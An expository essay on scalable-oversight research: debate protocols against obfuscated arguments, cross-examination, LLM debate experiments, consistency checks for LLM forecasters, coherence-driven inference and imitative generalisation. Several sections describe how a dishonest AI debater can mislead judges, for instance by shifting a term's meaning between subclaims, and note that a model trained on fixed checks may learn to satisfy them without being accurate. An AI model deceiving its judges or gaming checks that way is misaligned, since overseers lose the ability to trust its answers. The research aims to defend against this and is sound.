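### Consistent arguments that nobody can refute

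Some false arguments survive cross-examination because they contain no ambiguity. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. Both debaters know at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which. Every copy of the dishonest debater will answer every question consistently, and the honest debater can only pick a range at random.

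Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In a 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. Barnes later said they hadn't established this robustly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a different kind of debate to deal with such arguments. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the debate continues there. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

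In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one subclaim is false and neither side knows which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and rules out all ten being true. If the prover picks one and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

The estimator also has to be consistent from one round to the next. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count more, the prover's reward for a round is

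*a* × (*m* − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim in the previous round. The prover first sets *a* to +1 if it thinks *p* is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The estimator then gives probabilities for the new subclaims, and *m* is 1 or 0 depending on whether subclaims drawn at random from these probabilities support the claim. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.9. If the claim needs two subclaims and the estimator now says there is only a 36% chance that both are true, a prover who predicted "too high" gains 0.54 on average.

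Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's gains small without using much more computation than the prover, if each claim splits into only a few subclaims. But an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few flawed ones won't change the majority. Adding up counts of primes isn't stable, because one wrong count makes the total wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims might be better left to proofs that a computer can verify.

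#### Why the ambiguity comes back

The reward for consistency applies to the estimator's probabilities but not to the prover's use of words. In the dispute over the primes up to 10, the prover must defend three claims: the two counts and the addition. Suppose the estimator knows that any fixed meaning of "between" makes at least one of them false, and gives each a probability of two-thirds. If the meaning were fixed and exactly one claim were false, a prover picking a claim at random would gain nothing on average. But a prover who can choose the meaning after picking a claim can always make that claim true, and so gains a third every time.

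The protocol has one rule against this kind of switching. In the last round, the system runs the prover again with no information about the rest of the debate and asks it for the relevant parts of its proof. Its answers therefore all come from a single proof, for the same reason that an isolated prover's answers amount to a single assignment. In the formal version, where a proof is a numbered list of bits, this rule is enough because bit 40 is the same bit in every branch.

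Ordinary words have no such numbers. One copy of the prover can include the 5 when asked only how many primes lie between 5 and 10, and another can leave it out when asked only whether the two counts can be added. Neither copy needs information about the debate, because its question shows which meaning is convenient. Cross-examination avoids this with a direct question about the word.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and theirs covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, and that human judges who see only the claims at the bottom of the tree might not notice. They write that cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator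 debate doesn't, and list combining the two as an open problem.

A natural way to combine them is to let the estimator ask earlier copies of the prover what a term means before giving its probabilities. The estimator could then give a low probability to whichever claim the answer makes false, so the prover would no longer gain by picking that claim. Someone would still have to show that the guarantee against obfuscated arguments holds with this change, and the estimator would have to work out which terms to ask about.

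### Experiments with language models

Cross-examination should be much easier to test with language models than with people. An experimenter can question an earlier copy of a model just by giving the model the transcript up to that point and adding the question. The two 2026 experiments described here instead compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate lets a weaker judge assess answers more accurately than consultancy does, in subjects where the researchers can check the answers. Its title indicates a favourable result. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy was no different after debate than after consultancy. When the researchers gave the judge a belief beforehand,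 debate strengthened that belief. In one condition, accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for judges with well-founded beliefs and fell by 9.1 for those with mistaken ones.

Neither comparison can show whether cross-examination helps, since testing that would require running the same debates with and without it. The result for mistaken judges is still a reason for caution, because cross-examination depends on the judge changing its decision when it reads two conflicting answers.

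The debates in such a test would also need several levels of subclaims. Buhl and colleagues note that most earlier experiments had few levels. In a shallow debate, the judge can read nearly everything, so a debater who switches between two meanings of "the iceberg" has to do it where the judge can see it.

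## Separate answers about the same facts

Cross-examination compares what copies of a debater mean by a word. The comparison is simpler when the answers are numbers, as in forecasting. If separate branches estimate the probabilities of related events, a program can check, years before anyone knows the outcomes, whether the estimates are consistent with the laws of probability.

Suppose the root has one branch estimate the probability that a bridge will open by June, and another the probability that it won't. The first answers 0.6 and the second 0.5. Either number is acceptable alone, but the two should add up to 1. If each branch is willing to bet at its own odds, a trader can profit from the mismatch by selling the first branch a bet for 0.6 that pays 1 if the bridge opens by June, and the second a bet for 0.5 that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet pays out, so the trader takes in 1.1,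 pays 1 and keeps 0.1.

A reconciliation pass can remove the conflict by lowering both answers by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45. But the true probability may be 0.9, and nothing in the two answers shows this.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. If the true probability is 0.9, the expected scores are as follows.

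| Answers | "Opens by June" | "Doesn't open by June" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6 and 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.215 |
| Reconciled (0.55 and 0.45) | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| Accurate (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Reconciling the answers helps a little. The average score falls by 0.0025 whether or not the bridge opens in time, so the gain doesn't depend on the true probability. But the gain is only 2% of the possible improvement, and the answer to the first question gets worse, because 0.55 is further from 0.9 than 0.6 was.

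### Ten checks on forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They used eight language models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with several styles of prompt. They took 242 questions from two forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles. All had known answers by late August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Another model turned these questions into groups of logically related questions, and the forecaster answered each one in a separate query.

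The researchers score a violation by imagining a market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities and moves its prices as people trade. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee. Because the prices move, answers of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't give a profit of only about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057. The higher score is reasonable because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts that chance at 1%. A second score measures how far the answers are from those of a forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts how often each event occurs.

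The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's violations, measured by the trader's profit, and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What the probabilities should satisfy | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
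| Consequence | If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q, given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
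| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over whether Q happens | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations were higher with the second score, at 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this is because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 between the forecasters' Brier scores and their error rates on a general knowledge test. Consistency therefore seems to provide some information about accuracy that the test does not, though there were few forecasters.

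A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 0.5 to every question still passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only the "but" check, because 0.5 plus 0.5 is 1 instead of 0.5, and the two conditional checks, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25. The two conditional checks also tracked accuracy best. A check may be more useful if a forecaster can't pass it by always giving the same safe answer, although the "and" check can be passed this way and still tracked accuracy fairly well.

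The models often failed these checks. On the website questions, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks. Newer models may fail much less. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from questions about events up to 2028, so researchers can compare future forecasters before the outcomes are known.

### Repairing forecasts one at a time

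If consistency goes with accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. The researchers tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates logically related ones and asks GPT-4o-mini all of them, including the original. It then works out the consistent set of probabilities that a trader would use to bet against the model's answers, and returns the new probability for the original question. The researchers also had the system repeat this procedure on its own answers, up to four times.

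The system became more consistent on the checks it used for the repair, but it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. The bridge example suggests we shouldn't expect much more, because the guaranteed gain applies to the pair of answers together and the system returns only one of them.

The repair also does not guarantee that answers will pass the consistency check it uses. Suppose the model answers three wordings of one question with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the system receives the first wording, it averages that answer with the second and returns about 0.55. If it receives the second wording, it may average that answer with the third and return about 0.65. Each returned answer has been reconciled with one other answer, but the two still differ by 0.1. The same can happen when isolated branches each reconcile their own answer with only one other. The root would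 have to adjust all three answers together to avoid this.

### Choosing which statements to accept

Adjusting numbers doesn't help when one branch reports that a bridge closed for repairs and another reports that it closed after a flood. Coherence-driven inference is a more general method that reconciles statements. It comes from work by the philosopher Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt in the 1990s. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) proposes using language models for the part that people previously did by hand.

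Each statement becomes a point in a graph. Two statements that bear on each other get a link with a weight between −1 (they conflict) and +1 (they agree). The method then looks for the best way to divide the statements into an accepted and a rejected group. The coherence of a division is

−(the sum of the weights of all links between the two groups),

so it is high when conflicting statements end up in different groups and agreeing statements stay together.

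*Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (Huntsman, 2025) gives an example with three statements: (a) X is hot, (b) X is bright, and (c) X is cold and dark. The first two are compatible, so their link has weight +1. Each conflicts with the third, so those links have weight −1. There are four ways to divide the statements.

| Division | Weights of the links between the groups | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
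| a, b and c together | none | 0 |
| a and b against c | −1 and −1 | 2 |
| a and c against b | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| b and c against a | +1 and −1 | 0 |

In the best division, "hot" and "bright" are on one side and "cold and dark" is on the other. But the formula is symmetrical, so we can't use it to decide which side to accept. "Hot" and "bright" are separate claims and neither is evidence for the other, so the two-to-one count isn't a reason to accept them, and X may well be cold and dark.

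The usual solution is to give priority to statements that someone has observed or already established. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applies this to six statements from the televised meeting between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025. The best of the 32 possible divisions separated three statements favouring diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory and its broken agreements. Using information from outside the graph, Huntsman regarded one statement in the second group as an objective fact and the other five as speculative, so he accepted the second group and rejected the first.

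#### When the established fact supports a falsehood

Another example from Huntsman and Thomas, which they use only to explain the method, shows how this can go wrong. It has nine statements about the Netherlands, including three rival claims about the capital (Amsterdam, The Hague or Nijmegen). Two other statements are that parliament is in The Hague and that the prime minister lives there. Four divisions tie for the highest coherence, and all four group these two statements with the claim that The Hague is the capital.

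The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its parliament is in The Hague. This arrangement is unusual, so the true combination of statements is slightly less coherent than the false one. Giving priority to an established fact makes no difference here. If the root accepts that parliament is in The Hague, the best division leads it to accept the false claim about the capital as well. The root would have to establish the capital directly.

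One division accepts that Amsterdam is the capital and that parliament and the prime minister are in The Hague. Huntsman and Thomas mention that this division is nearly optimal and could become optimal if the weights changed a little. A cautious root could therefore compare several of the best divisions and investigate the statements on which they disagree.

#### How well models build the graph

A program can find the best division exactly for a few dozen statements, so the result depends mostly on the links. Huntsman and Thomas tested whether language models get these links right. They started with 76 random graphs of 5 to 23 points and used a program to write statements to match each one. Statements such as "q₁ is P AND q₂ is P AND q₃ is P", where each q stands for a thing and P for a property, were closer to formulas than to ordinary sentences. The researchers gave a model all the statements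 in one prompt, asked it to reconstruct the graph, and scored the result from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Graphs with few links | Graphs with many links |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In the revised version of *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) report that o1-mini and its two successors perfectly reconstructed half of the graphs with few links.

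A single error can leave the method unable to choose a division. In the three-statement example, if a model marks "hot" and "cold and dark" as compatible, three of the four divisions tie at 0. Huntsman's later papers therefore combine the graphs from many runs, typically 15 or more, by taking the median weight of each link. This removes random errors, but not those the model makes in most runs.

These test statements were also written so that any reasonable reader would agree on which ones conflict. Real reports are less clear. Huntsman and Thomas tried one real case, the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by an American warship that mistook it for a fighter jet. Thagard had built a graph of the captain's evidence by hand. GPT-4 rated the same pairs of statements, and Huntsman and Thomas judged its ratings better than Thagard's on the four pairs where the two sets of ratings differed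 most. They call this superhuman performance, which seems too strong for four pairs that they judged themselves. In two of the four, Thagard had recognised that the statements were compatible but marked them as conflicting for technical reasons.

The basic method is also limited because it links statements only in pairs. If three branches each give a different candidate a 40% chance of winning the same election, any two of the forecasts are compatible, but all three add up to 120%, as in the three-branch budget problem. Huntsman and Thomas outline an extension that rates groups of three or more statements together, but leave building and testing it for later.

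### Writing the assumptions down first

A shared specification would prevent some of these conflicts, but someone has to decide what to put in it. Paul Christiano proposed a way to decide this in his 2020 post *Learning the prior*. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

The purpose is broader than avoiding conflicts. A large model may learn things from its training data that no person knows, and its overseers would need that knowledge to judge its advice. They could train the model to answer their questions, but only on questions whose answers they can check, so nobody can be sure that it will answer the others in the same way.

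Christiano's idea is to put the knowledge into a text, called *z*, that people can use themselves. Suppose there is a collection of questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … with known answers *y*₁, *y*₂, …. A good *z* is plausible in itself, and a person who reads it can predict the known answers well. In symbols, the best text is the *z* that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*).

Here *P*(*z*) is the probability a person assigns to the text being true before seeing the data, and *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*) is the probability a person assigns to the correct answer when given only question *x*ᵢ and the text.

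For example, suppose the known cases are 20 past bridge projects, and the question for each is whether the bridge opened on schedule. Readers of one text learn that projects on soft ground tend to run late. They give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 in each case, or 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012 for all 20. Readers of another text are told that lateness depends on a complicated rule about the letters in the bridge's name. The rule happens to fit these 20 projects well, so they reach 0.95 per case and about 0.36 for all 20. But if people give the first text a prior probability of one in a thousand and the second one in ten million, the prior multiplied by the probability for all 20 cases is about 320 times larger for the first text.

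The sum in the formula has one term per question because the people answer separately. These people are branches in the usual sense, except that each has *z*. Any assumption they need to share has to be in the text, where it is explicit and someone can question it.

In practice, people can't read thousands of candidate texts and answer every question with each one, so a model learns to imitate their judgements during the search. Once the search has found a good *z*, people use it to answer some new questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers too. The method is called "imitative generalisation" because the model imitates how people use *z* to generalise from known cases to new ones, instead of generalising in its own way.

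One reader asked how Christiano's scheme differs from training a model to make predictions and explain them, and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. A model trained that way could give explanations that don't match the real basis for its predictions. In Christiano's scheme, people make the predictions using only the text, so they will predict badly if it omits the real reasons.

#### A text too long to read

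A useful *z* for twenty bridges may fit on a page, but one that holds everything a large model has learned from its training data could run to millions of pages. No person could judge whether a *z* that long is plausible, or find the passages relevant to a question.

The obvious response is to split *z* into passages and have separate people judge them. But the probability of the whole text is not the product of the probabilities of its passages. For passages *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on, it is

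*P*(*z*₁) × *P*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × *P*(*z*₃ | *z*₁, *z*₂) × …

and so each reader needs all the earlier passages. If page 12 assumes that the population will grow and page 900,000 that it will shrink, both pages may be plausible alone, although the text that contains them can't be true. Plausibility is a global constraint on *z*, so the specification that was supposed to keep the branches consistent can have the same fault as their answers.

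The search requires only a judgement of whether a proposed change makes the text more or less plausible, not *P*(*z*) itself. A person with AI assistants could look into that, but they would have to find the passages that the change affects, which may be anywhere in the text. Alternatively, two AI systems could debate whether *z* is plausible. Barnes described imitative generalisation to Filan as an addition to debate, so the two methods would then depend on each other. This dependence isn't circular if each debate concerns a small enough question, but nobody has shown that the questions can be kept small.

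Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, because of open questions like these. The later *Notes on Learning the Prior* similarly treats it as an instructive idea to work through rather than a complete plan for alignment.

Sharing even a short *z* has the same drawback as sharing the population figure in the economic forecast, because the root gets no information about how uncertain the shared text is. Suppose the second-best text scores half as high as the best one (in probability, not logarithms). For some new bridge, branches that read the best text give a 90% chance of opening on time, and branches that read the other give 30%. If every branch receives only the best text, they all answer 90%. A root that uses both texts and weights them by their scores would answer 70%, and the gap between the branches' answers would show that the forecast depends heavily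 on which text is right.

### Consistency among answers nobody can check

Christiano has also suggested using coherence directly in training. Suppose people who know no French train a model to answer questions about the tone of French texts. They can't tell which answers are correct, but they can ask several related questions about one text and reward the model when its answers are consistent. For example, if the model describes a text as a furious complaint, it shouldn't also predict that the text will please the recipient.

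In an online discussion of this idea, Christiano argued that there are many bad ways to answer questions and that each new check rules out more of them. Staying coherent under any line of questioning takes a lot of work and more or less requires a model to understand what people mean by the words. The remaining question is whether telling the truth is the easiest way to pass all the checks. He thought it might be, especially if the model also tends to carry honest habits over from questions that people can mark.

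The commenter he was talking to doubted this. A model can be coherent and still often wrong, and models anywhere between that and full accuracy may be coherent too. Training on coherence would then make the remaining errors harder to spot. The commenter gave such training less than a 1% chance of working by itself, partly because developers who rewarded plausible-looking output had often received output that was only plausible. Christiano replied that nobody had made a serious attempt. For instance, the human raters in those projects had not asked several questions about the same text and compared the answers. The commenter accepted this but remained pessimistic.

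They also disagreed about how far one answer can be used to verify another. If an answer follows from its subanswers by a known rule, such as adding up a bill, correct subanswers and a passed check guarantee that the answer is right. The commenter objected that this is rare, since the subanswers usually leave several answers possible. Christiano himself pointed out another weakness, that training can remove a conflict by changing a correct subanswer to fit a wrong answer.

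The commenter's doubt is strongest for checks that use only logic. Ten yes-or-no questions with no logical connection to each other can be answered in 1,024 ways, only one of which is entirely correct. Whichever set of answers a model starts from, it can consistently answer any number of combined questions, such as whether the answers to the first and fourth are both yes. These checks therefore eliminate all contradictory answers, but none of the 1,023 consistent sets that contain a falsehood. If people verify three of the ten facts themselves, 128 of the 1,024 sets remain.

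Christiano's checks are meant to compare the answers with what people already know about complaints and tone, as well as test their logical consistency. Many of the false sets are implausible by this standard, but the truth is sometimes the less plausible option, as with the Dutch capital. Paleka and colleagues add that an AI system trained on a fixed list of checks may learn to satisfy the list. They suggest having a second system look for new checks that the first will probably fail.

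French is a convenient subject for an experiment because a French speaker can grade the answers afterwards. If training on coherence works as Christiano hopes, it should raise both consistency and accuracy, whereas ArbitrageForecaster's repairs reliably raised only consistency.
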